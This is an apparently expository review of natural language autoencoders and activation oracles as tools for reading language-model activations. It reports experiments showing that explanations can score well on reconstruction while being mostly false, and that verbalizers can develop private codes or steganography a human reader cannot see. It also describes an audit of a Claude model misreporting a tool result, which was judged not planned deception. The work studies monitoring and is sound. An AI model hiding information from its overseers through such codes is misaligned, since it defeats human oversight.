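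Under Anthropic's working definition, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares vectors rather than claims. Because the FVE is an average over thousands of numbers, one false statement in the explanation may hardly change it.

Joint training also removes a safeguard that some of the translation experiments had. Moon and colleagues translated text back into the original language with systems that had not learned from the translations being tested. In an NLA, the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's own explanations. If the verbalizer regularly wrote "Paris" for treaties signed in Vienna, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the activation for Vienna from "Paris", using a code that human readers would not know.

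### Why the explanations are readable

The loss does not reward readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the explanation doesn't even have to be related in meaning to the activation, as long as the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. They use two other methods to make the text readable.

The first is a warm start, which was needed because untrained copies of the model produced nonsense. A language model doesn't normally receive activations from its later layers as input. The researchers therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activation at the cutoff point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description.

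The prompt asked Claude for the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting the next words, and for what that model must be "thinking about". The researchers say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. One text, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's description included the formal chronicle style, the expected account of a cabinet meeting and the need to complete the word "Joseon". The verbalizer therefore learns to write like an analyst describing a model's thoughts before any training in rebuilding activations.

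The second is a penalty for drifting away from this style. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer's overall objective is roughly

−log ‖h − ĥ‖² − β × D

where D measures how far its word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the penalty "preserves the fluency of explanations".

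In their early experiments, some runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Even with both measures in place, writing quality fell as the FVE rose. In informal tests, removing the logarithm from the objective made the writing substantially better at the same FVE, but it slowed training and slightly lowered some other scores.

Fluent explanations are therefore a sign that the warm start and the penalty have worked, but not evidence that the reconstruction has succeeded, let alone that the text is true.

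Some of the fluent text may not contribute to the reconstruction. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes NLAs trained on the open model Qwen3-8B with an added penalty for length. A very small penalty made the explanations 28% shorter and barely changed the FVE (+0.007). A slightly larger one made them about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by 0.015. The post suggests that much of a normal explanation may be there only because of the style penalty and because nothing discourages useless text, though some of the reduction came from stating the same ideas more tersely.

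With the highest penalty, the verbalizer usually repeated only the last few words of the input, or only the last token. These words are very useful for rebuilding the activation, but a reader learns nothing new from them. This resembles the copying that made the round-trip test in translation misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw their NLAs quote sentences from the input, although this did not dominate. An NLA cannot copy the whole input, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer than that.

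### How much content survives the round trip

The FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by roughly the same amount. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

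To test whether the explanations had also become more informative, the researchers built five tests from cases where they could be fairly sure what an activation should contain, and had a language model predict the answer from the explanation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they tried, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test. The answers are known because they follow from the input, and the researchers expect that a language model given the full input would do well on all five tests. The tests are therefore better for comparing versions of an NLA than for showing that NLAs reveal anything new.

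Within a single training run, a higher FVE went with more informative explanations, but this did not hold between models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout than those for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The comparison is hard to interpret because the three models differ in many ways, but it gives little reason to prefer an NLA for its higher FVE.

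The share of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose. This is the developers' most important measurement for anyone who wants to use the FVE to judge adequacy. If better reconstruction depended on getting the facts right, false claims should have become rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude, more reassuringly, that reinforcement learning probably does not cause the false claims directly, though they say they might have expected further training to reduce them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that false claims became more common during reinforcement learning in a smaller NLA with an ordinary warm start.

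In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method and tested more directly what gets lost. The idea comes from translation, where "cycle consistency" means that a text translated into another language and back should come back close to the original. The system used activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev warm-started it on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby words, with no summaries by Claude, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using four candidate descriptions per activation and a penalty to keep the text coherent.

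The reconstructions were close to the originals, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means two activations point in exactly the same direction). Chalnev also had the system describe and rebuild 1,000 activations, then looked for the original most similar to each reconstruction. In 95.7% of cases, that was the activation the system had described.

The descriptions were much less accurate than this result suggests. In one text, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description has Sarah giving away marbles. A description like this can still pick out the right activation from 1,000, because few of the others are likely to involve a girl giving away countable objects. Chalnev says the result mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

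Chalnev then compared the descriptions with linear probes on the same activations. A language model answered the same yes-or-no questions from the description and the weight the reconstructor had given each token in it. The table shows how often each method was right, using the activation at the last token.

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
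| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the language question. Chalnev suspected the cause was training only on English text, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%. Even so, the probe did better on every question. The descriptions preserved topic and tense well but lost much of the other information.

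The descriptions did even worse on arithmetic. Chalnev gave the model problems such as "4 * 7 = " and looked at the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit every time, so the activation contained it. None of the 50 descriptions gave the right answer, and only about half included its first digit. Most gave numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15 regardless of the problem.

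This version is small, with descriptions of at most 128 tokens, and Chalnev calls the post an interim report. The figures do not measure how much a larger NLA leaves out. But Chalnev's explanation for the weak descriptions applies to any NLA. Training rewards text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original activation, and a good guess at the original passage does that just as well as a description of what the activation means.

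### Which claims are true

To find out which claims in NLA explanations were false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that could be checked against the input, judged whether each one was true, and classified it by specificity. They consider Haiku's judgements generally reliable, with some mistakes. They chart the results, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the percentages. The examples come from a text about Korean historical records.

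| Kind of claim | Example | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person, place or thing | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | A supposed quotation from the text | 24% |

This NLA recovered 61% of the variance (an FVE of 0.61), even though about three-quarters of its specific claims were false.

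Most of the false claims had some connection to the input. In the Korean example, one explanation wrongly named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the Joseon dynasty, as the historical source. A reader who knows some Korean history would find the claim believable and need the original text to see that it was wrong.

A single explanation can also mix true and false content. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The explanation of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers edited the explanation and used the edited version to change the activation, they got the model to rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead. But the original explanation also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket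 and painting in the summer, neither of which was in the prompt.

All of these percentages are for claims about the input, which can differ from what the activation encodes, as with the model that answered in Russian. They are the best available check on the verbalizer's reliability, but they do not measure how adequately its explanations describe the activation.

### Tests of wording, single claims and repetition

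Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the verbalizer might encode hidden information in the form of its text, such as the order of the snippets or an odd choice of words, which is called steganography. To test this, they paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction's FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on.

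This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but it does not rule out one that depends on false content. A paraphrase or French translation of "the treaty was signed in Paris" still mentions Paris. If the reconstructor has learned to use a false claim, it can still do so after these changes, much as the return system could use "Biotech" because the first system had left it unchanged.

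Two other changes lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. The researchers do not count this as clear evidence of hidden information, because both changes remove content. This is reasonable for the short summary. The coherent rewrite is harder to interpret, since at least one of two contradictory claims must be false. The rewrite may have removed the true one, or several wrong guesses together may tell the reconstructor something that no single one does, as three similar-sounding wrong surnames might narrow down the right one. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

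The reconstructor can also be used to test claims one at a time. The researchers deleted a single claim from an explanation and recorded how much the error increased:

change in error = error without the claim − error with the full explanation

On average, deleting true claims did more damage to the reconstruction than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor depends more on true content. But the pattern was noisy within individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. This means that some false claims help to rebuild the activation, which is a problem for using the test to check individual claims.

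To show that recurring claims are more reliable, the researchers generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim in the final one. Recurring claims may be more reliable partly because a random invention is unlikely to come up twice. But a systematic mistake might well recur, since the same verbalizer produces every explanation and neighbouring activations share much of their content.

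Because of these results, the researchers advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to specific claims that recur. They did this when Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its tool had returned 492. Some explanations mentioned deception and an awareness of being wrong, which would be alarming if the model had planned to mislead the user. But these themes appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens, so the researchers concluded that the model had probably noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

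Checking for repetition takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to explain every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens, and real audits often involve longer ones. An auditor therefore has to choose which parts to read, and can miss a claim that recurs elsewhere.

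## How mostly false explanations pass the rebuilding test

A reconstruction score measures whether an explanation contains enough information to pick out an activation, which an explanation can do without being true. At a party, "the doctor by the window" can lead a guest to the right woman even if she is a lawyer. Something similar may explain how the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt activations fairly well from explanations whose specific claims were mostly false.

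### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld give the fullest version of this argument. It has four steps:

1. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To get close, the reconstructor has to work out which activation the text refers to. It does not have to know what that activation does in the model.
3. A false statement about what the activation does can therefore leave the rebuilt activation where it was, or move it somewhere just as close.
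4. So a good score does not show that such a statement is true.

Their example is an explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Researchers could tell these accounts apart by altering the state and watching the model, because each account predicts different behaviour.

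One objection is that descriptive words do affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward, and the model then gave even numbers when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the explanation of one activation to describe a penalty instead of a reward, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit changed the reconstruction, but point out that the score gives credit only for that change. The change in the model's answers showed that the state had something to do with the choice, and the score includes no such test.

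Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the deletion experiment, in which the reconstruction depended more on true claims than on false ones, and more on related false claims than on unrelated ones. They think closeness to the text explains both results, since true claims about a text are usually the closest to it. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

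Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of the point. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and h the activation. Let σ be a rule that turns each possible text into a different one and can be undone, for example by exchanging "Vienna" and "Paris" wherever they occur. Now suppose that a new verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and a new reconstructor undoes σ before it reads. The result is the same as before:

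R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The new explanations produce the same rebuilt activations as the old ones, so their reconstruction scores are also the same. But anyone who reads the new explanations will think the treaty was signed in Paris. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that an explanation is true when people read it as ordinary English.

These arguments show that false explanations can pass, but not that they often do. Denamganaï notes that among the NLAs that training actually produces, better reconstruction may still go with explanations that contain more truth a reader can understand. One reason to expect this is that both halves of an NLA start as copies of a model that has already learned what "Vienna" means, and the warm start trains them to use such words normally. The best evidence for this comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose explanations became more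 informative as the FVE rose in all three Claude models they tested. However, those NLAs had all learned from summaries that were meant to be accurate, so the explanations might owe their accuracy to the summaries and not to the reconstruction training.

### Starting an NLA on false statements

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this by changing the warm start. Denamganaï cites their experiment as a real example of high reconstruction with poor explanations. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For the usual NLA, Claude described each text normally. For the false-start NLA, the researchers told Claude to identify the text's important features and then write something related to them but completely false. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages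 in the 14th century. Both NLAs then received the same reconstruction training.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit. They could not check whether a claim was true of the activation, so they call it "plausible" if it is true of the text. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's meaning, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

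| | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual NLA | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False-start NLA | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false-start NLA almost caught up in reconstruction, but more than 99% of its claims were still false. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more accurate but had the opposite effect on the usual NLA, which lost nearly two-thirds of its plausible claims while its FVE rose.

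This means that a rising FVE is no sign that an explanation contains fewer false claims. It does not directly contradict the finding that Claude's explanations became more informative, because that finding came from tests of whether a reader could answer particular questions from an explanation. An explanation can contain the answer along with many false claims.

The two NLAs' explanations were wrong in similar ways. One test passage recommended doing exercises against a partner's resistance after a session on a gym machine, and broke off mid-word at "manual exer". Both explanations mentioned exercise and quoted "exer", but made up nearly everything else. The usual NLA called the passage marketing for rehabilitation equipment, while the false-start NLA described a book.

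Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may explain the high FVE. For instance, the description of the textile workshop correctly gave the final word as "wheat", but then connected it with Japanese pottery. The instructions for a normal warm start also ask for a final paragraph about the end of the text. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. When the researchers trained another NLA on only the final paragraphs of Claude's normal descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score can therefore come from a few words that anyone with the text can see.

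The researchers suggest a second explanation, which may also apply. Claude probably made up different kinds of false claims for different texts, one kind for recipes and another for court cases. A reconstructor could learn this pattern and use a false claim as a clue to the real subject. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributed.

Reconstruction training removes some false text. In one control, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's descriptions. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with that sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. In another control, Claude wove a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage appeared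 in 9% of explanations after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. By the end, two explanations in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

The difference is probably due to the 150-token limit on explanations. A sentence that is the same every time uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, so the verbalizer does better without it. But a false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor. The Carthage results are reassuring about fixed biases in the warm start, but they are not evidence that training removes false statements in general.

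The researchers studied only one fairly small, older model and trained on 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Even their usual NLA made far fewer true claims than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so a larger NLA might respond differently to a false start. An NLA also doesn't need the false claims to work. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that briefly rewarding verifiably true claims at the end of training made explanations substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests except steering.

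### Reversing one claim at a time

The false-start experiment compares whole NLAs. Dingeto instead changed claims one at a time in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, to find out which claims the reconstruction depends on.

Dingeto's reconstruction score is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation ĥ and the original h, adjusted for chance:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f)

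Here f is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations they were not meant to match. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To test a claim c in an explanation z, a language model reverses that claim alone, replacing it with a false alternative and leaving everything else as it was. The grounding of the claim is the resulting drop in the score:

grounding of c = r(z) − r(z with c reversed)

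If an explanation scores 0.84, and changing "Vienna" to "Prague" lowers the score to 0.78, the claim about Vienna has a grounding of 0.06. A claim counts as grounded if the drop is larger than a chosen threshold.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average. But of the 1,517 specific claims that Dingeto tested, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Almost any of these claims could have been different without much effect on the score.

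The method depends on precise edits. When an editing model also rewrote other parts of the explanation, the extra changes made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. Dingeto therefore used a model that got 99.3% of its edits right, and filtered out the invalid ones.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by their effect on the reconstruction. When an activation was known to encode a topic, this method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the reversal test were equally insensitive, the real share of grounded claims would be about 7% or 8%, though this is a rough estimate because topics may be easier or harder to detect than specific facts. Repetition could also hide grounding. If an explanation mentions both Vienna and the Austrian capital,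 the reconstructor can still use one when the other is changed.

A claim can also be true but ungrounded, either because the rest of the explanation already gives the reconstructor what it needs or because the activation never contained that fact. For this NLA, Dingeto's probes suggested that the activations often don't contain the facts. If an activation encodes a peace treaty but not the city, an explanation that mentions a peace treaty may allow a good reconstruction, and adding an invented city doesn't lower the verbalizer's score.

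Other changes to the explanations support the idea that the score depends mainly on gist:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor depends on the content words, but it seems to use them in combination. A passage that mentions a dynasty, a king and court annals is recognisably about royal history even if the king's name is wrong.

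Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from explanations like these. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote short accounts of aspects such as the topic or the user's request. It then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two details. A judge, also a language model, read the NLA's explanation of an activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that the explanation best supported. The judge's score is the share of false versions that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so random choice gives 0.5.

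Some false versions look suspicious even to a judge with no useful evidence. To allow for this, Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversations and used the result as a baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, which closed 12% of the gap to a perfect score. With the conversation itself, it scored 0.999 against 0.603, which closed 99.7% of the gap. The second figure is somewhat inflated because another model had already read the conversations and removed false versions it could not reliably reject. Explanations from an NLA for the open model Gemma-3-12B were more useful but still closed only 26% of the gap.

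The judge did much better when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's explanations. The explanations usually contained enough to identify the conversation, but not enough to tell which details of an account were right. This is close to what Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts, although they are mainly concerned with claims about the model's processing, and these were claims about the conversation.

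### Private codes

In the Qwen NLA, most invented details appear harmless to the reconstruction. It would be more troubling if the reconstruction depended on a false claim. Dingeto looked for this in an artificial setting where the right answers were known. He trained small language models on thousands of stories, each made by filling in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLAs read an activation from after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. Because the activity and ending came later and were chosen at random, the activation could not contain them.

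In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The NLA's explanation put her at a market with a mirror, then had her paint and find a shell. Its reconstruction score was 0.94, and reversing each claim gave these results:

| Claim | True? | Score after reversal | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Yes | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| She is at a market | No | 0.84 | 0.10 |
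| She has a mirror | No | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| She paints | No | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The name is the only true claim, but changing it makes almost no difference. The claim that matters most is that Mia paints, although the story had not yet mentioned any activity. The word must have helped the reconstructor recover something else about the activation, such as the place or the object.

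Dingeto calls this a private code. If the verbalizer happens to write "paint" more often for some activations than for others, the reconstructor can learn to associate the word with those activations. The verbalizer then gets a better score for using the word in those cases, which strengthens the association.

Codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace. In the affected parts of the explanations, the share of grounded claims was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of true claims.

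A false claim can be grounded without being part of a private code. "Market" might help any reconstructor if the true place were a shop, and the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates Korean history. To rule this out, Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations. With it, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims that had been grounded remained so, though a reconstructor that was simply worse should have lost those too.

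Dingeto also trained an independent reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of facts, and the results were nearly the same. The codes therefore seem to lie in the choice of words such as "market" and "paint" rather than in sentence structure.

### Whether real NLAs use private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden coding when they paraphrased, reordered and translated their NLAs' explanations. A code like the one in Mia's story would survive these changes, which is one reason both findings can hold.

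The artificial stories may also make codes unusually likely. During the warm start, the verbalizer learned to describe every part of a story, choosing from only 8 to 20 possible words for each part, even though it had no way of knowing the activity or the ending. A verbalizer that writes ordinary English about ordinary text has more ways to pass on information truthfully.

Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen NLA gives some evidence that codes are rare in its explanations. A code requires false claims that the reconstruction depends on, and the audit found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of specific claims, true or false. The audit may have missed some coded claims, but they can hardly account for most of the score.

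Denamganaï tested for codes in real NLAs by exchanging reconstructors between the Qwen and Gemma models. Each reconstructor turned the explanation and the candidate accounts into activations, then chose the account whose activation was closest to the explanation's. For Qwen's explanations, Qwen's own reconstructor had no advantage over Gemma's (the difference in gain was −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to 6.8). For Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's NLA uses some private conventions.

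When Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, however, Gemma's own reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and the reason is unclear. Both reconstructors were also poor at separating true from false accounts, so there was little success to compare. The results suggest that private conventions differ between NLAs and are not the main reason explanations fail to convey details.

Explanations can also be useful to reconstructors they were not made for. Denamganaï cites work by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor used explanations from another model's verbalizer. Reconstruction got worse by an amount equal to about 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. That loss may come partly from private conventions and partly from ordinary differences between the models.

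These tests used small open models, so they don't settle the question for Anthropic's NLAs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the deletion experiment is some evidence against widespread hidden codes, because true claims mattered more on average than false ones, whereas in Mia's story the false ones mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect enough training to eventually produce hidden codes, although they have not seen this in their own runs.

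### Telling the routes apart

A false explanation can thus score well through its gist, through surface cues such as the last words of the text, or through a private code. Paraphrasing will not separate these routes, because it leaves all of them mostly intact. Other changes should affect them differently:

| How the explanation passes | Reverse a specific claim | Delete the part about the last words | Use an independent reconstructor |
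|---|---|---|---|
| Gist | Small drop | Small drop if the rest still gives the theme | Small drop |
| Surface cues | Small drop, unless the claim concerns the last words | Large drop | Small drop |
| Private code | Large drop if the claim is part of the code | Depends on where the code is | Large drop |

One explanation can use all three, but for the Qwen NLAs the evidence points mainly to gist and the last words. Readers can still learn something from explanations that pass this way if they treat the details as unreliable. With a private code, the false details may contribute most to the score. A claim's grounding is therefore useful evidence of its truth only if the reconstructor has not learned from the same verbalizer.

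## Telling a reading of the activation from a good guess about the text

A reconstruction score cannot show that an explanation is true, so researchers also test explanations against facts they already know. They take an activation from a text, ask a question about it, and check the answer. But verbalizers and activation oracles are capable language models, and they can often infer the right answer from the wording of the question, a few input words recovered from the activation, or general knowledge. In the treaty example, an oracle might correctly answer that the treaty was signed in Austria even if the model under study never computed the country. The oracle could have recovered the word "Vienna" and supplied "Austria" itself.

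### How activation oracles learn to answer

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a prompt that contains a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, they take its own activation h at each placeholder and add a stored activation v, scaled to the same length:

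h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The copy then writes its answer as ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues train it on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Question | Source of the activations | How the researchers know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the assistant's tone? | Conversations in which the assistant has been told how to behave | From the instructions |
| Is this statement true? | Texts from seven existing classification datasets | From the dataset's labels |
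| Which words came before or after this? | Up to 20 neighbouring tokens in ordinary text or conversations | From the text itself |

More than half of the examples are of the last kind. In all three, the answer is in the text or follows from it, so training rewards an oracle for recovering nearby words and reasoning from them as much as for reading anything deeper. The training also doesn't teach the oracle to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

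Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, starting from their NLA verbalizers. Rewording a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, the question could be why the assistant had given an answer, or whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern. The oracles also produced confident explanations that had nothing to do with the text. In a test involving a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's explanation was that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

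These oracles learned to answer questions from a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. But any question gives an oracle hints for a plausible answer. If the researchers had asked whether Claude took the user for a Russian speaker, a "yes" could have been a guess. The NLA mentioned Russian without being asked, which the researchers consider stronger evidence.

An unprompted description can still contain the verbalizer's own reasoning. Chalnev points out in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that a verbalizer may recover the start of a calculation and then solve it while writing the description. A reader could not then tell from the description whether the activation contained the result.

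### Answers that do not need the activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. They re-examined a test from earlier work that asks for facts such as a country's currency or the constellation a star belongs to. One verbalizer had been trained on the same kind of questions about hidden instructions as activation oracles. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activation.

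The text-only copy did at least as well as the verbalizer. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64% across six kinds of fact. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. The scoring may even have favoured the verbalizer, because the answer had to appear within 20 tokens and the text-only copy, which was untrained, tended to be wordy.

Li and colleagues then showed that the activations contain enough of the input to make this possible. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from all the activations at one layer, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. It matched or beat the verbalizer on four of the six kinds of fact. A good score on the test therefore cannot rule out that a verbalizer is reconstructing the input and answering from that, though the experiment does not prove that verbalizers do this.

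To test whether a verbalizer reports its own knowledge or that of the model it is given activations from, the researchers trained models on biographies of invented people. They then asked the verbalizer about a person when the input did not contain the answer. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted the cultural associations of their name, and the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and with invented names and countries it was zero. When the verbalizer was given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers fitted the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts that model had learned.

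They also reversed the test, training the verbalizer on the invented facts but not the model it was reading. The verbalizer gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, although that model had never encountered these people.

The verbalizer may have scored zero partly because the facts were hard to find in the activations. In a related test, probes trained on the activations recovered the facts only 18% to 38% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also built a version of the shuffled test. Average accuracy for three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with their full training, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The input contained only a name and the facts did not follow from it, so these oracles were probably reading something from the activations.

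### What each control rules out

A control removes or replaces one thing that could have produced the right answer. If the score stays the same, the original score isn't evidence that the answer came from what was removed.

| Control | What the reader receives | What an unchanged score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The input text and the question, without the activation | The task does not require the activation |
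| Question only | The question alone | The wording or general knowledge is enough |
| Swapped activation | The question and an activation from an unrelated text | The answer does not depend on the activation's content |
| Same words, different context | Activations from identical words in two different passages | The answer depends only on the nearby words |
| Untrained reader | The usual activation and question, but the reader has had no training on activations | The training did not help |
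| Randomised model | Activations from a model whose parameters are random numbers | The answer does not depend on anything the model learned |

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied several of these controls to the released oracles for Qwen models. Their question-only test used topics on which Chinese models give false answers for political reasons. The oracle, itself a version of Qwen that had already learned the facts, did at least as well without the activation as with it.

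The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to change course in the middle of its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that another language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% were left.

How an oracle compares with a text-only reader depends on how many activations it receives. In a similar test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation. It needed about 20 activations to match a text-only reader. With 50 it scored 2.10, which was better than the text-only reader but still low.

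A text-only reader is also at a disadvantage if only the oracle was trained on a million questions. A fairer control is to train the same model on the same questions, giving it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text-trained model performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. Even if the result held on every task, an oracle could still help show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information.

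Swapping activations is like replacing the source sentence when testing a translation metric. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report this control in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. Their model writes example texts that strongly activate a given direction. A judge shown eight examples for a direction built from a known concept picked that concept from ten options 95.8% of the time. When the examples belonged to another concept, the judge never picked the original one, so the judge was not inferring the answer from the list of options alone. Examples from an untrained model scored 19.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

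A harder version of the test keeps the words the same and changes what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. At 54 points in its reasoning, they inserted the same neutral words into both versions and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it answered that information was missing for more than half of the complete puzzles. Either the oracle failed to detect the difference or those few activations did not contain it, and a probe on the same activations could help to tell which. Bauer and colleagues include a same-words test in their benchmarks, and their improved oracle did considerably better on it than the original.

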